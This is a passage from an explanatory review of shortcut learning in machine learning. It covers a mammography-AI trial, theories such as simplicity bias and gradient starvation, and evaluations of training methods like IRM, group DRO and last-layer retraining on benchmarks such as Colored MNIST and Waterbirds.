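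The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This met the trial's goal of showing that the new method was not appreciably worse, but the 12% difference in the software's favor was not statistically significant.

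Screening with the software also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, reports these figures and no significant rise in false alarms.

If the software had depended heavily on a cue that failed in Swedish clinics, the AI group should have had more missed cancers. Held-out tests and most outside tests can't provide this evidence, because they don't show how doctors will act on the results. But the trial doesn't show which features the software used. A cue that stayed reliable throughout the trial would have done no harm, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram and may have corrected some of the software's errors. The result therefore applies to the software and radiologists working together in a program like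 Sweden's.

It also applies to a particular version of the software. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial's exact results may not carry over to it.

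Conditions can also change between a successful test on stored images and everyday use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the images, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the radiologist. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new data had a different distribution, and the score at which the software flagged a mammogram needed recalibration.

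## Why training settles on the easier cue: explanations since 2020

Sometimes a model relies on a cue because the cue improves its score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that using a spurious feature can lower a regression model's error on data like the training data. The cue that was right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the intended feature, is an example. But this doesn't explain why a large network would identify cows by the grass instead of their shape, since shape is more reliable and the network can use both. In experiments since 2020, networks have often learned only the easier of two features, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one.

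### Simple features win

Testing this requires a definition of "simple". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) called a feature simpler if the boundary it needs to separate the two answers has fewer straight pieces. Each input in their artificial data was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one answer and negative for the other, so a single cut at zero separated them. Each of the other 49 fell into one of five bands that alternated between the answers, so separating them took four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to determine the answer.

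After training, the team shuffled the first number among the test examples so that it carried no information, and the networks' performance fell to chance. When the team shuffled the other 49 numbers instead, performance stayed perfect and the networks' confidence hardly changed. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide network still did not use the banded numbers when there were 249 of them. When trained without the simple number, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same amount of data, so they were able to learn the bands.

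The team then made the simple number ambiguous in 10% of examples, so that the best rule based on it would score 95%, and gave the other numbers seven bands each. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the held-out test, and about 50% when the team shuffled the simple number. Relying on the simple number therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points even on the held-out test. Trying many combinations of training settings did not help. On the training data the same networks scored 98.4% to 99.9%, above the 95% possible with the simple number alone, so they had apparently memorized many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the bands.

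Standard image networks did much the same with pictures that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. All four networks the team tried used only the digit, although GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone. This extends the finding beyond small networks, but still only on data that researchers assembled from two separate features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the early demonstrations relied on such datasets because features are easier to define there. The paper gives a general definition of the bias and proves it for networks with one hidden layer.

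Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied which of two equally predictive features a network learns. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colors and one of ten textures. In one dataset, each shape always appeared in its own color, so either feature gave the answer. In another, each shape always appeared in its own texture. To see what a network had learned, they froze it and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from its internal activity. Color was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture.

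The same order held in untrained networks. Training widened the gap, and in some cases the less favored feature became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the answer perfectly. Networks favored shape over texture here, whereas the ImageNet networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested usually followed texture, so which feature is easier depends on the images.

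In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature even when a harder one was more reliable. A single layer can extract the easy feature. The hard feature required an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and neither input alone gives any hint of the result. The hard feature matched the answer 90% of the time, while the researchers varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched 80% of the time, a five-layer network already relied on it more than on the hard one. The network did learn the hard feature when the easy one predicted the answer poorly. However, it had only 256 training examples, and more data might have changed the point at which it began to favor the easy feature.

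### How a learned cue starves the other features

These experiments show the preference without explaining it. One explanation follows from the way most classifiers measure their errors. Write the right answer as y = +1 or −1 and the network's output as f. The margin m = y·f is positive when the network is right, and large when it is right and confident. The logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, is

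loss = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Training moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For one example, that direction is

−∂(loss)/∂w = σ(−m) · y · ∂f/∂w, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The factor σ(−m) determines how strongly the example pulls on the weights. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.047 at 3 and 0.0067 at 5. Suppose the network learns the easy cue first, and the cue alone brings an example to a margin of 5. The network would also have learned the intended feature from this example, but the example's pull is now about 1/75 of what it was at the start because little error remains.

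*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory. In its simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were moved slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. A penalty on large outputs restored the curved boundary, but longer training, other network designs and several standard ways of discouraging overfitting did not. This supports the explanation, because the penalty keeps margins small, so the examples continue to influence training.

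The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* concerns two features of strengths s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the larger. If z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker feature, then

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

so strengthening the first feature weakens what the network learns of the second. The proof assumes two possible answers, two features that partly overlap in the same examples, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. The effect can also be useful. If the dominant feature stays reliable on new data, starving the weaker ones prevents some overfitting.

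The figure of 1/75 applies only to examples where the cue is right. If a network so far uses only a cue that agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the margin is negative and the pull is strong in the other 5%. The cue's weight stops growing when the two kinds of example balance, at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. Both kinds still pull toward an intended feature that is always right, with a combined strength of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, about a fifth of the initial 0.5. If the cue fails only once in 1,000 examples, the combined pull is 1/250 of the initial value. Starvation is therefore severe when the cue is almost perfect and much milder when exceptions are common, unless the network memorizes the exceptions, which removes their pull too.

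### Two causes that remain in easy tasks

Simplicity and starvation both explain why a network passes over a feature that is harder to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which the intended feature is easy to learn, because it always determines the answer and a straight boundary is enough to use it. Linear classifiers trained on these tasks still relied on the cue, even though it was sometimes wrong.

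A simple linear example seems to rule out reliance on the cue. Suppose the intended feature is a single number equal to the answer, +1 or −1, and the cue usually equals the answer too. The four possible examples are the corners of a rectangle. Given unlimited time, training a linear classifier on the logistic loss leads to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. On this rectangle, that classifier ignores the cue, however often the cue agrees with the answer.

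Real intended features are not single numbers. In handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more training examples, perhaps because a bigger collection contains more odd ones. This opens a cheaper route. The classifier can use the cue for the majority of examples, where it agrees with the answer, and needs the intended feature only to correct the few exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights that would separate the exceptions alone, divided by the size that would separate everything, in both cases without the cue. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

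1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

For example, when r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue lowers the margin of a majority example by 2w, or at least 1.2, so every such example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. If the exceptions are as numerous as the rest, r is near 1 and the cue gets almost no weight. The team calls this a geometric skew.

The other cause, statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every example has equal influence on the weights, so a cue that matches the label in 95% of examples gains weight in proportion to its size times 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later steps could remove that weight, but by then the examples have little influence. The cue's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 steps to a million.

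To isolate the second cause, the team put two copies of every image in a dataset, one with a matching cue and one with a misleading cue. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stays the same, but networks trained on the enlarged set depended more on the cue. The effect appeared in both a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

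The theorems cover only linear classifiers, with a cue that takes two values and is unrelated to the intended feature among examples with the same answer. In that setting, Nagarajan and colleagues show that a classifier does not rely on the cue when both skews are absent. They don't expect these two skews to be the only causes of failure in deep networks, and one of their experiments produced a failure that the theory doesn't cover. They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal, and trained a ResNet on them. Its accuracy fell by about 20% or more when every test photograph was green.

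### Larger networks and rare groups

A preference for small weights also helps explain why enlarging a network can make it less accurate on rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image collections in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the cue is the person's sex. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is a water or land background. Ordinary training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every model size, so they reweighted the examples to make each group count equally.

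With reweighting, the narrowest CelebA network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Widening the network improved its average accuracy but reduced its worst-group accuracy to below 40%. On Waterbirds, a small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while models large enough to fit all the training data reached 57.6% at best. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had classified every training example in those groups correctly, evidently by memorizing them.

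A model that can fit every training example has to memorize the ones its main rule gets wrong. If the 95/90 example had 10,000 training cases, the cue rule would leave 500 to memorize and the intended rule 1,000. Memorizing an example requires larger weights, so training that favors small weights favors the cue. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so if they count heavily in the training loss, it has to learn a rule that works for them. Reweighting the exceptions this way makes no difference in the end for a linear model large enough to fit every example, because training leads to the same max-margin classifier either way.

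In simulations, increasing model size no longer did harm when the groups were equally large or when the team replaced the cue with noise. The team also discarded CelebA images at random until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group and 88.9% on average. The narrow network trained on the full dataset reached 74.4% and 88.7%.

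The accompanying theorem assumes a more extreme case than the experiments. It concerns a linear model with one intended feature, one cue and many noise inputs, and it requires the cue to be right for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. The experiments on photographs are better evidence that the effect occurs in practice, but the CelebA model was a 10-layer network, and the Waterbirds model was a simple classifier on top of a fixed, pre-trained network. Sagawa and colleagues also cite work in which larger models coped better with other kinds of distribution shift, so these results don't show that larger models are less robust in general.

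*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias toward simplicity can harm one group if its examples are more complex for the model, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

### A proof for an XOR target

Most of the theory so far treats the network as linear or nearly so, which leaves out how hidden units come to respond to new combinations of inputs. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow that process from random weights to the trained network. They train both layers of a two-layer network together on the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of examples at every step.

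Each input has d numbers, all +1 or −1. The answer is the XOR of the first two:

y = −x₁x₂,

which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are the same. The third number is the cue. It equals the answer except in a fraction λ of cases, and the remaining numbers are random. Earlier work had shown that this kind of network learns XOR from a number of examples only slightly larger than d, apart from logarithmic factors, if there is no cue. With the cue present, training goes through these stages:

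1. In a very short first stage, each hidden unit's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that every unit pushes the answer in the direction of the cue.
2. The weight on the cue then grows exponentially. The weight on the XOR feature can grow at a similar proportional rate, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about √d, because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone correlates with the answer. By the end of this stage, the cue determines the network's answer on nearly every input.
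3. For most of the training time, the margin γ on ordinary examples is large. The cue's weight still grows, but more slowly, in proportion to 1 − λ − σ(γ). The growth of the XOR feature shrinks roughly like e^(−γ), so the cue suppresses it more strongly the longer training continues.

The network trains for about as many steps as it would have needed to learn XOR alone. As d increases, its accuracy at that point approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where the cue is wrong. The third stage is another case of gradient starvation, now proved for a network that learns its own features.

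The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the exceptions must become vanishingly rare as the inputs grow. If they stay at a fixed rate, the cue's weight stops growing when σ(γ) reaches 1 − λ, the same balance point as in the 95% calculation above. In simulations with 100 inputs and frequent enough exceptions, some hidden units then learned XOR, while others kept the cue. For a single idealized unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the XOR feature grows from there:

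R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.28 when the cue fails in 5% of cases, 0.091 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. So reducing the exceptions from 5% to 0.1% makes the intended feature grow about 20 times more slowly. On this account, a network may rely on a cue partly because training ended too soon, and the rarer the exceptions are, the less realistic it is to keep training until the network learns the intended feature.

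Batch size may also matter. In experiments with colored digits, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* finds that a network learned the color before the digit. Adding random noise to the images increased its reliance on color, and using smaller batches reduced it. The paper also proves that training on the whole dataset at each step favors the shortcut, while training on small random batches favors the intended feature. The proof uses a squared-error loss and exactly two features, and it assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw such parts emerge in only some of their simulations.

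### Early layers and late layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how different layers of a deep network contribute to shortcut learning. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 photographs with a digit as a watermark in one corner. For each dataset, they made a clean training set, in which the cue did not predict the answer, and a skewed one, in which they altered up to 127 of every 128 images to make the cue match the answer. On the watermarked photographs, a ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, misclassified 4.3% of clean test images after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training.

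They divided each network into six blocks and trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data at the same time. Two comparisons matter:

- Encoding is the error that disappears if the early blocks learn from clean data while the later ones still learn from skewed data. It measures how far the early blocks make the cue available.
- Forgetting is the error that remains if the early blocks learn from skewed data but the later ones learn from clean data. It measures how far the early blocks have lost the intended feature.

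They moved the dividing line one block at a time to calculate how much each block adds to the rise in error. The table gives each block's percentage of the total rise for ResNet-18.

| Cue and measure | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, encoding | 2 | 11 | 26 | 46 | 16 | 0 |
| Watermark, forgetting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 76 |
| Background, encoding | 7 | 12 | 19 | 27 | 35 | 0 |
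| Background, forgetting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 67 |
| Sex, encoding | 1 | −3 | 9 | 23 | 65 | 6 |
| Sex, forgetting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 80 |

Networks pick up the watermark in fairly early layers and a person's sex in late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. For all three cues, forgetting is concentrated at the end of the network. The 76% for the watermark means that a final layer trained on clean data would remove about three quarters of the extra errors, even if every earlier block were trained on skewed data. Much of the intended feature must therefore still be present but unused, which makes "forgetting" a slightly misleading name.

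When Tsoy and Konstantinov changed one block at a time in the watermark experiment, no block in ResNet-18 accounted for more than 66% of the encoding, and the six shares added up to well over 100%. The blocks' effects overlap, so the shares in the table depend on the order in which the dividing line moves.

Among these results, the layer measurements come closest to ordinary practice. They cover four network designs, including a transformer, and use real photographs and pre-trained starting weights. They still require a known cue and a clean version of the data, and the networks are small by current standards. The layers that encoded the cue also varied greatly, and the dataset and network design explained over four fifths of that variation. A repair that adjusts particular layers would therefore have to be fitted to each dataset and design.

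## Training against known cues, 2019 to 2026

If a network contains the intended feature but gives it too little weight, changing the training might increase that weight. Kaushik and colleagues added edited reviews and sentence pairs to the training data. Other researchers have kept the examples and changed the training objective. Most of their methods need information that ordinary training ignores, such as the source of each example or the value of the cue in it.

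### Correlations that vary between sources

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed using differences between data sources, which they call environments, to identify cues that may fail. Suppose cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and in 90% of those from another. Grass predicts cows well in both countries, but its reliability varies, while the appearance of the cows themselves stays the same. A correlation that differs between the available environments may well differ again in the next one. Developers usually lose this evidence because they shuffle the data from all sources together before training.

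A small regression problem shows what pooling the data does. A number x₁ helps cause the answer y, and a second number x₂ is an effect of y:

y = x₁ + noise, x₂ = y + noise.

The noise in x₂ has a variance of 1. x₁ and the noise in y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction from x₁ alone is y = x₁ in both environments. The best prediction from x₁ and x₂ together weights them 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data therefore relies almost entirely on x₂, and its errors have no upper limit if something other than y starts to determine x₂.

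Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimize Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every single environment.

The condition requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features it receives. Features that include the grass violate it, because the best classifier for the second country would give grass more weight than the best one for the first.

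This problem is hard to solve, since every condition is an optimization problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used a simpler version in practice. It fixes w as a single number, 1, that multiplies the model's output, and penalizes the model if changing that number would lower the loss in any environment:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts compared with ordinary accuracy.

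### Colored MNIST

The standard test of this idea is Colored MNIST, which adds a color cue to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the recipe:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. Flip the label at random in 25% of cases. The result is the answer that the model has to predict.
3. Color each digit red or green to match its final label, then switch the color in some cases: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

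Each training environment has 30,000 pictures and the test environment has 10,000. The two obvious rules have the following accuracies.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the color | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Follow the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

As in the 95/90 example, the cue, here color, is more accurate than the intended feature on the training data, by 85% to 75% on average. But the color's accuracy differs between the two training environments, and IRM can use that difference.

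Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the pictures to two numbers, x₁ for the digit and x₂ for the color, each +1 or −1. This makes it possible to work out the penalty by hand. With the loss ½(f − y)² and a model f = c·x₂ that uses only the color, the derivative inside the penalty is

c² − c·m,

where m is the average of y·x₂. That average is 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.6 in the second, so no value of c except zero makes the derivative vanish in both. For a model that uses only the digit, the average is 0.5 in both environments, and c = 0.5 satisfies the condition exactly. A strong penalty therefore rules out the color rule and leaves the digit rule alone.

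In this reduced problem, ordinary training produces a model that relies on color, gets 90% of the test cases wrong and has a test loss of 0.985. IRM produces a model that uses the digit rule and has a loss of 0.375. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5.

### When the penalty fails

Kamath and colleagues then changed the percentages so that the digit predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, while the color did so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The practical version of IRM now did worse than ordinary training.

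| Method | Loss in the training environments | Loss when the color is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full condition | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical penalty | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full condition requires the classifier to be right, on average, for each combination of features. The practical penalty only tests whether scaling all the outputs by the same factor would reduce the loss. A model can pass this test by being too confident when color and digit agree and not confident enough when they disagree, so that the two errors cancel. Adding training environments that differ only in how often the color is wrong does not help, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the scaling factor is linear in that rate. A model that makes the derivative zero at two rates therefore makes it zero at all of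 them.

All three models in the table give yes-or-no answers that follow the digit, so each is right 90% of the time everywhere. They differ only in their confidence. The example proves that the penalty can leave a model dependent on the cue, but it isn't a case of a harmful shortcut.

Kamath and colleagues also describe a counterexample by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the training environments barely overlap. A model can then nearly satisfy the practical objective by memorizing the environments, but on data far from them it does no better than a model trained the ordinary way. The method can also reject the right rule because of sampling noise, since a rule that is equally reliable in two populations will rarely be exactly equally reliable in samples from them.

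*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on a different set of colored digits, using code from IRM's inventors, and found it no better than ordinary training. Each of the two labels had two colors, and the environments differed in how often each color appeared. IRM depends on having environments in which the cue's reliability differs. The paper's description suggests that the labels had no colors in common. If so, color identified the label equally well in every environment, and IRM had no basis for discarding it.

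### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training on several sources, or domains, and testing on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine of them, including ordinary training and IRM, under identical conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks. Both had helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

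Their main concern was how researchers choose the model they report. Every method has settings, such as the strength λ of IRM's penalty, so researchers train many versions and keep one. Some researchers did not explain how they chose, so they may have used the test domain. That would favor a new method if its baseline had not been chosen the same way. Also, most earlier work on two of the datasets had used ResNet-18, a fairly small network.

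Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and chose among the results in three ways. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets and the accuracy on Colored MNIST when the environment with the reversed color was held back for testing.

| Data used to choose the model | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | Ordinary training, reversed color | IRM, reversed color |
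|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the model was chosen. Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on the four datasets checked, including Office-Home, a collection of pictures of household objects, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. The paper credits a larger network, more varied alterations of the training pictures and careful tuning. It also points out that the older methods might improve with the same changes, so this second comparison doesn't refute the earlier papers.

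When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM on Colored MNIST with the reversed color, it worked only if they chose the model using test data. On pictures from the training environments, a model that follows the color scores about 85% and one that follows the digit scores 75%, so anyone choosing by accuracy will discard the models in which IRM succeeded. Holding out one training environment to choose the model doesn't help, because the color is still right at least 80% of the time there. A developer with labeled pictures from the test environment can see that the color has reversed, but developers often don't have such pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider choosing on test data a valid way to compare methods, and they recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

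DomainBed is better evidence about robustness in general than about removing one known cue. Most of its datasets change the style or setting of the pictures, such as from photographs to sketches, and only Colored MNIST reverses a cue by design. On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, ordinary training scored 47.2% at new cameras, IRM 47.9% and the best method 49.3%. The background is a plausible shortcut in those pictures, but none of the nine methods received a label for it.

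### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, uses more specific information. Each training example has a group label, and training tries to

minimize, over all models, the largest average loss in any group.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the usual algorithm, which keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of groups with high losses so that they influence the model more. An optional adjustment adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant, because a model usually generalizes worse to small groups.

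How well group DRO works depends heavily on how the groups are defined. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest loss over environments amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' losses. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the label in both training environments, so it also predicts the label in any weighted mixture of them. DomainBed's version of group DRO treated each domain as a group and scored 10.0% with the reversed color. If the groups instead separate digits whose color matches the label from digits whose color doesn't, weighting the groups equally makes color useless for predicting the label.

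The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,498 training pictures of landbirds on land, 184 of landbirds on water, 1,057 of waterbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. The background therefore gives the right answer in 95% of them. The adjustment for group size adds about eight times as much loss for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

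Garg and colleagues also compiled a table of published results on Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-color task for several methods, including Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining, which need fewer group labels.

| Method | Pictures with group labels (Waterbirds / CelebA) | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
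| Group DRO | 5,994 / 182,637 | 90.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 1,199 / 19,867 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 1,199 / 19,867 | 92.1% | 96.7% | 86.9% | 91.1% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 27 points and lowered average accuracy by less than 5. The averages evidently weight the groups by how common they are in training, because a model with 63.3% accuracy in its worst group could not average more than 91% if all four groups counted equally. Since the figures come from different papers, gaps of one or two points between the special methods mean little, but the gap between all of them and ordinary training is too large to be explained by differences between papers.

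Like the reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues tested, group DRO can fail if the network memorizes the rare examples. Their training loss then falls close to zero, so the method stops raising their weight. Users therefore add a strong penalty on large network weights, or stop training early, to make the network learn a rule that works for the rare groups.

### Just Train Twice

Labeling the group of every training example is expensive, so Just Train Twice uses a model's mistakes to estimate which examples are rare. Developers train a first model for a short time, list the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model with those examples weighted more heavily. The method relies on the first model mostly following the cue, so that its mistakes are mostly examples where the cue is misleading.

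Garg and colleagues derive a formula for how well this kind of selection works. Let ρ be the share of examples where the cue matches the answer, and ε the chance that the first model departs from the cue. The share of its mistakes that belong to the rare groups is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

In Waterbirds, the cue matches the label in 95% of the training data, and the rare groups make up the other 5%. If the first model departs from the cue 2% of the time (ε = 0.02), the rare groups account for 72% of its mistakes. Their share falls to 17% at ε = 0.2 and to 5% at ε = 0.5, which is no better than picking examples at random. The method therefore works best when the first model relies almost completely on the shortcut. The first round also has to stop before the model memorizes the exceptions to the cue, because a model that gets every training example right leaves no mistakes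 to list.

Just Train Twice still requires a group label for every picture in the validation set, because its users choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on that set.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed an even simpler fix in 2022, called deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. Retraining the last layer changes only how much weight each feature from the earlier layers gets, so it can't add a feature that those layers don't supply.

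Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.1%, as high as group DRO, which can adjust the whole network. The frozen layers must therefore have contained enough information about the birds themselves, and the original last layer had given the background too much weight. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's measurements, in which a last layer trained on clean data removed most of the extra errors.

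Networks for this test are normally pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so the network may have had the useful features before it was trained on Waterbirds. The result therefore doesn't show that it learned the birds' appearance from Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender's study bears on the separate question of how well the method works for a network that starts from random weights.

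### Eight examples of each rare group

Delzer and Bender tested group DRO, last-layer retraining and three newer methods with very little data. Most of their datasets had 800 training pictures and 200 for validation, and the cue was right 98% of the time in at least one of the two classes. Each rare group had 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures. The cues included the brightness of a background, the opacity of a watermark and the color cast of tissue slides from two hospitals. They used ResNet-18 networks without pre-training.

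The newer methods start from tools for explaining a model's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction v in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue, and replaces the activity a with a − v(v·(a − z)), where z is the average activity for pictures without the cue. Every picture then has the same amount of the cue.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction, but retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to changes along it.
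- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture slightly until the model changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the right answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label.

The table averages the results over all nine datasets, for the experiments in which the methods that use group labels received correct ones.

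| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Last-layer retraining did far worse than on Waterbirds, but it had only 32 pictures, which came from the network's training data. The network usually classified all of them correctly already, so the remaining error was too small to change the last layer much, as in gradient starvation. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using pictures that the network has not trained on. On a dataset of ovarian follicles with 93 pictures per group, the network had classified only 81.6% of the retraining pictures correctly. There, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method. Because the study changed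 pre-training, the amount of data and the source of the retraining pictures at once, its results don't show which mattered most.

CFKD's lead also needs some qualification. Bender helped invent the method. It used no group labels, but it needed judgments on four altered versions of every picture, or about 4,000 for a typical dataset. A model trained on balanced data supplied these judgments in place of a human expert. That is much more help than the other methods received, and a hospital with enough balanced data to train such a model could use it instead of CFKD. CFKD also failed on one version of the tissue slides, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not find out why.

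Group DRO was less impressive but steadier, raising the average over the four groups on all nine datasets, though by only 0.3 points on one. P-ClArC also raised that average on every dataset. RR-ClArC could do very well, but small changes in its settings altered the results drastically.

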